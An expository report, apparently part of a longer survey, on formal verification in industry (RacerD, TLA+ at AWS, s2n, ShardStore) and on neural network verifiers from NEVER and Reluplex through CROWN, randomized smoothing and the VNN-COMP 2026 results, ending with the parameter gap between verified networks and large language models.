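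In return, Facebook gave up the guarantee that RacerD, the part of Infer that looks for data races, would find every race. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. RacerD's developers had planned to release a tool that could prove the absence of races, but they dropped that goal when the engineers converting Facebook's Android app to run several tasks in parallel asked for help a year before the tool was due. They proved instead that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races. Programmers made over 2,500 fixes with it in the year to March 2018. In that year, people observed only three races in the Android app that RacerD had missed, and all three misses came from errors in RacerD's own code. That is a good record, but it can include only the races that somebody noticed. RacerD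 would be unsound as a verifier, because it can give a clean report on code that still has races.

### Designs without their code

In 2011, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, began using formal methods to check designs instead of code. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how they adopted TLA+, a specification language created by Leslie Lamport. A TLA+ specification describes the states a system can be in and the steps that lead from one state to the next, including lost messages and crashed machines. A model checker then looks for any order of steps that breaks a requirement. People and ordinary tests can't cover nearly all the possible orders. Two machines that each take ten steps can interleave them in 184,756 ways, and three machines in more than five trillion.

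Tim Rath designed the part of Amazon's DynamoDB database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. Rath tested the code with simulated failures and wrote informal proofs, which exposed several bugs, then learned TLA+ and wrote a specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of failures and recoveries that could lose data. The shortest version had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Newcombe and colleagues listed the results for several systems:

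| System | Component | Lines of specification | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S3 (file storage) | Network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager | Shared data structure | 223 | More confidence, but missed a bug |
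| Lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and verified an optimisation |

These specifications are short enough to change along with the design. When Rath later added a way to move data between centres, extending the existing specification was enough, and the checker found a subtle bug in the first version of the feature. On another team, a bug surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer there spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. The checker also showed that the fix the team had already reviewed did not work.

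Amazon verified its designs in TLA+ but did not verify that its code implemented them. Engineers new to TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the program matches the verified design, and *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) answers, "we do not know". The model checker also covers only instances of limited size and checks only for the failures engineers specify. It missed the lock manager bug because nobody had specified that the system must eventually make progress.

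Some failures involve no logical mistake. If a server slows down briefly, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests, which slows it further until it is useless. Newcombe and colleagues knew no feasible way to predict this from a specification. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (2025), Brooker and Desai wrote that Amazon increasingly uses simulation to study such behaviour, and that the tools are still at an early stage.

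### A proof that reruns with every change

Amazon connected proofs to production code in s2n, its open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. s2n had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Engineers from Amazon and the verification company Galois set out to write proofs for parts of it that would keep working as the code changed daily.

They began with HMAC, a method for checking that nobody has altered a message, and divided the proof by how often each part changes. The basic security property, that nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits, almost never changes. The published standard had changed once since 2002, but programmers change the C code all the time. The team connected the security property to the standard in a proof assistant and rarely has to rerun that part of the proof. A tool called SAW translates the C code into logical formulas,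 and automatic solvers check whether the formulas match the specification.

The code check runs on every proposed change, alongside the ordinary tests, and takes about ten minutes. Rewriting the inside of a function often doesn't require changing the proof, because SAW starts from the new code each time. Changing a function's inputs or the data it stores can break the proof. In roughly the first year, the proofs ran 956 times and engineers had to repair them three times, each time before code review ended. Some of those runs followed changes to code that the proofs didn't cover, so the repair rate for relevant changes was higher than three in 956. That is still a far better record than seL4's, but the software is much smaller and more regular.

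The ten-minute check covers only some message lengths. SAW can check HMAC only for messages of a fixed length, and checking every length up to the 16-kilobyte limit would take too long for daily use. The team therefore checks six hash functions, each with three key lengths and six message lengths, for a total of 108 combinations chosen to reach every branch of the code. This covers every possible message of those lengths, but it is not a full proof. It also assumes that the underlying hash functions are correct.

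The initial work took about three months for HMAC, three for the random-number generator and eight for the handshake that opens a connection. The handshake work exposed a bug. Dodds (2020), in *Verification is Engineering*, reported that Galois's proofs for Amazon had grown from covering about 200 lines of C to nearly 3,000, with "a huge increase" in the work of maintaining them. The handshake code changed especially often. For a related encryption library, Amazon Web Services' *Formal Verification of AWS LibCrypto* (2024) reports that proof maintenance accounted for about 16 of the 616 changes submitted in 2023. That is under 3 per cent, but the count does not show how long each repair took.

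### A hash table as a specification

Even this seemed like too much work for ShardStore, the program that stores S3's data on disk. It had over 40,000 lines of Rust and changed frequently, and Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node*, considered full verification impractical. They instead wrote *executable reference models*, much simpler programs that should behave like the real ones from the outside. For example, ShardStore's index keeps its data in an elaborate structure on disk that has to survive crashes, but its reference model is a hash table, a standard way to look things up in memory. Together, the reference models came to 450 lines, about 1 per cent of the size of the implementation.

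A testing tool gives both programs the same random sequence of operations, such as storing a value, reading it back and restarting, and compares the results after each one. Amazon runs tens of millions of these sequences before every deployment. When the results differ, the tool tries to shorten the sequence so that a person can diagnose the bug more easily. It cut one failing sequence from 61 operations with nine crashes to six operations with one crash. For bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks, the team used a sound model checker on small critical pieces of code and tried random timings on larger ones.

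The checks kept 16 bugs out of production, including several that could have caused data loss. Two of the 16 were in the reference models, so even a 450-line specification contained mistakes.

Two experts worked on the checks full-time for nine months and a third for three, a total of 21 person-months. Per line of code, that is about a sixtieth of the effort the seL4 proof took, but the guarantee is much weaker. Bornholt and colleagues were at least as concerned with who would maintain the checks afterwards. The experts wrote their first models in specialised languages, then switched to Rust after discussing long-term maintenance with the ShardStore engineers. The engineers also use the models as stand-ins for real components in their ordinary tests, which gives them a reason to keep the models up to date. None of the engineers had a background in formal methods, yet after the first version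 they made almost all the updates to the models. By 2021, non-experts had been the last to edit 18 per cent of the lines in the test harnesses.

This approach gives up soundness, because random tests can miss bugs. In one case, they missed a bug in the code that handles cache misses because they gave a component such a large cache that this code hardly ever ran. A human reviewer found the bug. The team also had no effective automatic check for crashes during parallel operations.

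### Where Amazon still pays for proof

Newcombe and colleagues had reported that engineers could learn TLA+ and get useful results in two to three weeks. But according to Brooker and Desai, many engineers struggled with TLA+ once Amazon tried to spread it beyond the first teams. Those teams had probably attracted the people most likely to enjoy it. Since 2019, Amazon has also developed P, a language in which programmers describe a design as a set of machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when changing the service so that customers always read the latest version of their data.

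In 2023, Amazon also narrowed the gap between designs and code with a tool called PObserve, which checks the logs of a running system for behaviour that the P specification doesn't allow. This can expose a program that departs from its design, but only in the situations that the logs contain.

Brooker and Desai reserve full proof for critical security boundaries. Their examples include Firecracker, which separates customers' virtual machines from the computer that runs them, and Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. The Cedar team wrote a version in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved security properties of it. Customers use a separate Rust version, which the proof doesn't cover, so the team tests it against the Dafny version.

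Almost all this evidence comes from engineers describing their own employers' successes, and none of them ran a comparable project without formal methods. The bugs they report are specific enough to be convincing, but nobody knows how many others remained. The accounts agree that programmers will use formal tools on fast-changing code if the tools are automatic, quick and easy to maintain, but there is much less agreement on how strong a guarantee is worth having.

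### After retraining

These methods can apply unchanged to the ordinary software around a learned model, but Infer's way of saving work is the least likely of them to transfer to the model itself. A tool could treat each part of a neural network as a procedure and summarise the outputs it can produce. In the four-weight network described earlier, each half's output is never negative as long as $v_1$ and $v_2$ are positive, so the sum of the two outputs is never negative either. But even a small change in the training data can alter all four weights, and both summaries would then have to be checked again.

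s2n and Zoncolan are better precedents, because their tools can start again from the new code without human help. Retraining does no harm to that approach as long as the specification stays the same and the verifier can handle the whole network before the next version arrives. With s2n, the engineers met their time limit partly by checking fewer cases.

Finding a specification is probably harder. The s2n team could check its code against a standard that had barely changed since 2002, and the ShardStore team could check its code against a hash table. Companies use neural networks to recognise pedestrians partly because they can't write such a simple reference for that task. The previous version of the model could serve as a reference, but companies usually retrain a model to change its behaviour, so a disagreement between the two versions may be an improvement. Simple limits on a model's outputs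 are easier to keep fixed, though they cover less of what users care about.

Facebook's experience with timing should carry over more easily. A finding about a model is most useful while its developers can still change the training or delay the release. But acting on it is harder for them than for a programmer who gets a comment from Infer, because they may have to retrain the model, and retraining can break properties that the previous version satisfied.

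## 2010–2020: the first verifiers for neural networks

In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella presented the first verifier for neural networks, along with a warning about retraining, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined a network that predicts the position of an industrial robot's hand from the angles of its six joints. In all the training examples, the hand stayed within 35 centimetres of the centre of the workspace along one axis. They wanted to prove that the network's predictions stayed within that range for every possible set of angles.

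The network had one layer of three *neurons*, units that each add up weighted inputs and apply a fixed function to the sum. The function was an S-shaped curve, which solvers could not handle directly. Pulina and Tacchella's tool, NEVER, replaced the curve with boxes that covered it, so anything the solver proved about the boxes also held for the network. When the solver reported a violation, NEVER ran the real network on that input. If its output stayed in range, the boxes were too coarse, and NEVER tried again with narrower ones.

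The network's typical error was 2.4 centimetres, which would have looked very good in a test. But NEVER found joint angles that put the prediction more than 55 centimetres from the centre, and it could guarantee only that the prediction stayed within 57.5 centimetres. Narrower boxes made the check more precise but much slower. One check took 0.13 seconds with wide boxes, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

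The false violations were useful as training data. Pulina and Tacchella added one of these inputs, with the correct answer, to the training set and trained a new network, for which NEVER could guarantee 40 centimetres. Adding a second input brought this down to 35.5. But in some cases, retraining with a single extra example left NEVER unable to confirm a range it had proved for the old network.

### Changes too small to see

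Industry at the time used neural networks almost only where safety requirements were lowest, so few people needed such proofs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave people a better reason to want them. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network misclassify it. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a series of slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

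Random testing would have missed the problem. Targeted changes with an average size of 0.058, on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, reduced the accuracy of one handwritten-digit network to zero, while random noise of almost twice that size caused no errors. The altered images also often fooled other networks, including some trained from scratch on different data. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) recounts more than a decade of research on attacks, defences and explanations.

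Szegedy and colleagues' discovery gave verification researchers a property they could write down. Nobody can define a handwritten 3 mathematically, but it is easy to require that no change of at most δ to any pixel alters the network's decision about a given picture. This property, called *local robustness*, does not cover other pictures or guarantee that the original decision was right.

### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

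ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, offered properties to verify that were closer to what its users cared about. Its developers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

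Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still go wrong between the tested points. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier that covers the untested points too, and used it to check ten properties, seven of which are in the table.

| What the network should do | Networks checked | Result | Total run time |
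| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score "clear of conflict" well when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Never score "clear of conflict" worst under similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Advise a strong right turn when the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
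| Never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | Not reported |
| After "weak left", with large vertical separation, repeat it or advise "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations in the second row were acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the property had not allowed for. The last violation was a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that simulations had also found, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

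The run times for all ten properties add up to about ten days, and the slowest single proof took 50 hours. Retraining would mean rerunning the verifier on the new weights, but specialists would not have to repair proofs by hand the way they did for seL4. Ten days would fit easily into the two months between recent Claude models. But those run times are for ACAS Xu networks, which have only about 13,000 weights each.

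Reluplex's guarantee also had a gap like the one in Bentley's proof of binary search. The algorithm is sound for real numbers, but the program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Katz and colleagues regularly measured the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large. They acknowledged that these corrections increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

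### A network small enough to verify by hand

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to show how these verifiers work:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that $y$ is at most 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation uses *interval bounds*, which track only the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Both $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU returns at most 2, and $y$ is at most 4. This bound is correct but too weak, because interval bounds do not capture the fact that the two sums share their inputs. For $y$ to reach 4, $x_2$ would have to be 1 in the first sum and −1 in the second.

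*Linear bounds* do keep track of this. When $z$ lies between −2 and 2, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the straight line $z/2 + 1$, which touches it at both ends. Putting this line in place of both ReLUs gives

$$y \le \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

The $x_2$ terms cancel, which improves the bound from 4 to 3. Zhang, Weng and colleagues built this idea into a method called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN encloses each ReLU between an upper and a lower line. It then works backward from the output, one layer at a time, replacing each ReLU with one of its two lines according to the sign of the weight multiplying it, until only the inputs remain.

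A bound of 3 still does not prove the claim. At $z = 0$ the line is a full unit above the ReLU, and the only way to remove that error is to consider positive and negative inputs to the ReLU separately. With two ReLUs, there are four cases:

| $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | $y$ equals | Largest value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Positive | $2x_1$ | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | $x_1 + x_2$ | 2 |
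| Negative | Positive | $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$, and the claim holds.

*Branch and bound* does this with fewer cases by splitting only where the bounds are too loose. Suppose it first splits on the sign of $x_1 + x_2$. If the sum is negative, the first ReLU returns zero and the line for the second gives $y \le (x_1 - x_2)/2 + 1 \le 2$, so this half needs no more work. If the sum is positive, the bound is $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1$, which can still reach 3. Splitting that half on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ gives a maximum of 2 in both parts, so three cases are enough.

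Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete, since they can stop at a bound of 4 or 3 without settling the claim. Branch and bound is complete if it handles the final cases exactly. Once the sign of every ReLU input is fixed, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can find its exact maximum. If the claim had been that $y$ is at most 1.5, the search would have ended with a counterexample.

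### Why the cases double

A ReLU is *undecided* if its input can be either positive or negative. Each undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, so $n$ of them can require $2^n$ cases. The small network has two undecided ReLUs, and all four combinations occur. Ten copies of it with separate inputs would have 20 undecided ReLUs and $2^{20}$ possible combinations, or about a million. For the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, the maximum is $2^{300}$, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

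Reluplex postpones the splitting. It writes the network as linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method solves efficiently, and temporarily allows a ReLU's output not to match its input. It then corrects the mismatches one by one, and splits on a ReLU only after correcting it several times. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs. The 50-hour proof took 548,496 splits, far fewer than $2^{300}$.

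No such trick is likely to work for every network, because Katz and colleagues also showed that the verification problem is *NP-complete*. A method that was fast in all cases would give fast methods for thousands of other problems that experts widely believe have none. They proved this by building logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, then $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - c)$ acts as an "or", because it is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Many of these can be combined into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution.

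In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in this proof. One step assumed that one could guess a suitable input and check it quickly, without showing that the numbers in that input can be short enough for this. The repaired proof instead guesses the sign of each ReLU's input and solves the remaining linear problem. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. If the number of ReLUs is capped, however, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

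This result concerns the worst case, but tools can still improve greatly on a particular problem, as they did on ACAS Xu. According to Urban and Miné, Neurify was on average 5,000 times faster than Reluplex on these networks. By 2021, another tool, nnenum, could finish all the ACAS Xu benchmarks in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop. Because the networks and properties stayed the same, these speedups are good evidence that re-verification time can fall quickly.

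ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges as well as the ReLUs. In the small network, splitting the range of $x_1$ at 0 and 0.5 and applying linear bounds to each piece gives a highest bound of 2.4, which also proves the claim. An image has thousands of inputs, and there are far too many ways to split their ranges.

### Larger networks, weaker answers

Researchers who wanted to verify larger networks mostly gave up completeness. For a network with over 10,000 neurons, CROWN could guarantee in about a minute on one processor core that changes to one image were safe up to a certain size, though larger changes might also have been safe. Zhang and colleagues could compare CROWN with Reluplex only on small networks, where Reluplex found the exact limit but was orders of magnitude slower.

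Others started from *abstract interpretation*, the theory behind the aircraft-software analyser Astrée. Such an analyser uses a simple shape to enclose all the values a layer can produce, then computes another shape that encloses everything the next layer can produce from it. If the shapes are boxes, this amounts to computing interval bounds. Slanted shapes called zonotopes capture some of the links between values, and general polyhedra capture more but require more computation. Such an analysis is generally incomplete. Timon Gehr and colleagues first applied abstract interpretation to neural networks in a 2018 system called AI², and a successor, DeepPoly, combined it with linear bounds.

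| Year | Tool | Neurons in the largest network | What it checked | Complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | NEVER | 3 | Output range for all inputs | Yes |
| 2017 | Reluplex | 300 | Advice across regions of airspace | Yes |
| 2018 | CROWN | Over 10,000 | Local robustness | No |
| 2019 | DeepPoly | 88,500 | Local robustness | No |
| 2020 | DeepPoly on a graphics processor | 967,000 | Local robustness | No |

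The number of neurons in the networks that verifiers analyzed grew more than 3,000-fold between 2017 and 2020, but this greatly overstates the progress. Reluplex proved how a network behaves across whole regions of airspace. The later tools tried to prove only that tiny changes to one image would not change the network's classification of it, and they could fail to prove this even when it was true.

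Branch and bound later recovered completeness for somewhat larger networks by using graphics processors (GPUs). These perform the same arithmetic on many pieces of data at once, so the verifier can compute bounds for many cases in parallel. Adding plain CROWN to branch and bound does not make a complete verifier, because CROWN cannot detect when a combination of signs is impossible. For example, if the small network had a third ReLU with $x_1$ as its input, that input could not be positive while $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ were both negative, because those two add up to $2x_1$. To rule out such combinations, plain CROWN must be combined with a slow linear solver.

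*Beta-CROWN* (2021) removes the need for that solver by adding each sign condition to the bound with an adjustable weight. The resulting verifier is sound and complete, and it runs mostly on the GPU. If time runs out, the bounds computed so far are still valid, though they may be too loose to settle the question. Developers with a release deadline would probably find this more useful than a verifier that gives no answer until it finishes.

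### New operators and deeper networks

Coverage delay arises mainly because each new operator needs a sound rule. The line $z/2 + 1$ works for ReLU between −2 and 2, but tanh, an S-shaped function that many older networks use, needs its own rule. Tanh bends upwards below zero and downwards above it, so a line through the two ends of a range lies above the curve if the range is negative and below it if the range is positive. For a range that includes zero, CROWN searches for a line that passes through one end and touches the curve at another point. Once somebody had proved these lines sound, the rest of the method worked unchanged.

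Verifiers therefore gained support for new operators one at a time. CROWN extended a method for ReLU networks to tanh and similar activation functions. CNN-Cert extended CROWN to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. In 2019, POPQORN provided bounds for recurrent networks, which process sequences, including LSTMs. LSTMs dated from 1997, but for most of those 22 years there was no verifier to extend, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard the mathematics was. Each family of tools also has to add support for operators separately. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, although Reluplex's successor, Marabou, already supported them in 2019.

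Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, is more awkward. It calculates

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}},$$

so each output depends on every score, and a pair of lines in one variable is no longer enough. Suppose there are two scores, each between −1 and 1. Taking the worst case for each output separately shows that both probabilities lie between 0.12 and 0.88. This is sound, but it allows both to be 0.88 at once, although they must add up to 1. A classifier that uses softmax only as its last step can avoid the problem, because softmax never changes which score is highest. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use it inside many of their layers and multiply the results by other computed values, which requires yet another rule.

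General-purpose solvers have even more trouble with such functions. In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) noted that these solvers usually do not support exponentials, and that the only one they knew of that did was unlikely to find a proof involving more than four or five variables. They argued that even a simple ReLU classifier for handwritten digits, with 101,770 parameters, would be too large for any such solver. That seems fair for general-purpose solvers, but by then specialised tools could prove local robustness for much larger digit classifiers.

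Even with a rule for every operator, the bounds can be too loose to be useful, because errors build up from layer to layer. For example, if two values $u$ and $v$ lie between −1 and 1, one layer can compute $s = u + v$ and $d = u - v$, and the next can recover $u$ and $v$ as $(s + d)/2$ and $(s - d)/2$. Interval bounds put $s$ and $d$ between −2 and 2, and the recovered $u$ and $v$ between −2 and 2 as well, which is twice their true range. After 20 such layers, or ten doublings, the calculated range is 1,024 times too wide.

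Linear bounds are exact for this example because it contains no ReLUs. In real networks, every undecided ReLU adds error, which widens the calculated ranges in later layers. More of the later ReLUs then become undecided, and the lines that bound them fit less closely. Certified training is meant to limit this error by producing networks that are easier to bound.

### Voting with noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids these problems by not looking inside the network at all. It adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. If the noise on each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has a probability of at least $p$, which must be more than one half, then no change smaller than

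$$R = \sigma \cdot \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the winner. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share $p$ of its area to the left. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, it is about 2.33, so $R$ is about 1.16. The guarantee works because a small change to the input moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that a large majority cannot disappear.

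Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues typically used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1 per cent chance that a guarantee was wrong. The method is therefore not strictly sound, nor is it complete. The guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the original network, which may give a different answer on the unaltered image.

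Smoothing worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that was far beyond most exact verifiers. Cohen and colleagues' classifier labelled 49 per cent of test images correctly with a guarantee that the label would stay the same under any change of total size up to 0.5. Total size here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a typical ImageNet input of about 150,000 numbers, a change of 0.5 alters each number by only a third of one brightness level out of 255.

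Because randomized smoothing uses only a network's predictions, it can be applied to new image classifiers almost immediately, whatever operators they contain. Retraining a classifier requires no new mathematics, but users must repeat the sampling for every input that needs a guarantee. Text needs a different kind of noise and a new proof, because Gaussian noise makes little sense for words.

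## 2020–2026: verified networks and the networks in use

Researchers usually choose the networks they test a new verifier on, so their results are hard to compare. Since 2020, the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run many tools on the same problems. Its reports give the best evidence on the size gap between verified networks and those in use, but they need careful reading because the organisers cannot fully check the proofs they reward.

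### How VNN-COMP works

An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In a typical instance, a tool has 100 seconds to decide whether an image classifier is locally robust to changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel of one image. Related instances make up a *benchmark*, and their time limits usually add up to no more than six hours. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on Amazon machines that cost the same to rent. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools ran on a machine with one GPU and 24 gigabytes of graphics memory.

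A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if it guesses right at least 94 per cent of the time. On SoundnessBench, a 2026 benchmark with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 instances, but the organisers rejected its answer to the last one. It scored 440 points and lost to a tool that scored 530 by settling 53 instances with no mistakes. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

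If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce a counterexample. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof. A "proved" answer therefore counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. This rule helped SobolBox, which samples a network's inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and answers "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet in 2026 the tool got full marks on two benchmarks and credit for 115 proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that software can check.

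The competition has grown quickly. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), reported on eight teams and 20 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), again reported on eight teams, one of which withdrew, and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), listed 11 teams with 13 tools, and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Since 2024, benchmarks that receive votes from at least half the participants have gone into a regular track, and the rest have gone into an extended track.

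### What the tools solved in 2026

α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a GPU, won in 2026, as it had in the two previous years. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94 per cent, and all 245 in the extended track. Vibecheck, a verifier that AI largely wrote, came second with 3,108 regular instances.

The 94 per cent overstates what the tools can do, because almost a third of the regular instances come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without it, the figure is 91 per cent. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks: ACAS Xu, cersyve, Collins RUL, Dist Shift, LinearizeNN, LSNC-ReLU, MalBeWare, NN4Sys, Relusplitter, safeNLP, SAT ReLU, TLL Verify Bench and VGG-16. Its results on the other eleven were:

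| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Solved | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Challenging certified training | Not listed | 27 | 11 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| CORA (images) | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 84.4% | 15.6% |
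| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 88.5% | 11.5% |
| YOLO (object detection) | Unclear | 66 | 0 | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5–68 million | 8 | 12 | 95.2% | 4.8% |
| SoundnessBench (test of verifiers) | 1.7 million | 14 | 45 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 4,000–680,000 | 62 | 6 | 98.6% | 1.4% |
| MetaRoom (indoor camera movement) | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 99.0% | 1.0% |

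A solved instance can be a proof or a counterexample. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, but no tool proved any property.

The shares also depend on which instances a benchmark includes. The ViT and CIFAR-100 benchmarks leave out images that a method needing less computation can verify, so the tools would probably do better on unfiltered images. This effect can be large. On the Challenging certified training benchmark, which uses networks trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN left 37 per cent of the 60 instances unsolved. Those 60 came from a pool of 60,000. Given 1,000 seconds for each instance in that pool, the same tool had left only 5 per cent unsolved.

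ACT's result on the ViT benchmark in the 2026 tables looks suspiciously high. ACT finished tenth overall but reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but this benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most images with known counterexamples. In 2024, α,β-CROWN's developers found that another verifier, Marabou, was unsound on the ViT networks, because the optimiser it relied on could report no counterexample where one should exist. Until someone checks ACT's proofs, 123 is the safer count of verified instances.

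### Thirteen million to one

The ACAS Xu networks, with about 13,000 parameters each, are still in the competition nine years after Reluplex. In 2017, the slowest proof took 50 hours. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

The image classifier VGG-16 is at the other end, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

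The two transformers in the ViT benchmark are far smaller, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They have only two or three layers and use batch normalization in place of layer normalization. Layer normalization divides a layer's values by their spread, which changes with the input. Batch normalization uses numbers that stay fixed after training, so a verifier can treat it as a linear step. The networks label only 60 and 62 per cent of test images correctly.

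Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but some developers of open-weight models do. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Google's Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, nominally has two billion.

| Verified network | Parameters | Gemma 2 2B is larger by | Kimi K2 is larger by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 150,000 times | 77 million times |
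| Larger ViT | 76,000 | 26,000 times | 13 million times |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 14 times | 7,200 times |

For transformers, the size gap is about 13 million to one, even if local robustness counts as a useful property. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for any one token, but a verifier would have to cover every part that some permitted input could activate. The competition also provides no evidence that the gap is closing. VGG-16 has been its largest network since 2022, and its ViT networks date from 2023.

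### What the ratios leave out

Parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. The TLL benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, yet five tools solved the whole benchmark, partly because the networks have just two inputs. The ViT networks have about a thousandth as many parameters but 3,072 inputs, and the best tools fail on many images.

A network can even become harder to verify without computing anything different. Suppose the input $z$ to a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The ReLU then returns $z$ unchanged, and a verifier never has to split it into cases. But on that range

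$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(z-2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2-z) + 2,$$

and both ReLUs on the right are undecided. The Relusplitter benchmark uses rewritten networks of this general kind. α,β-CROWN solved all of its instances, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved 78 per cent.

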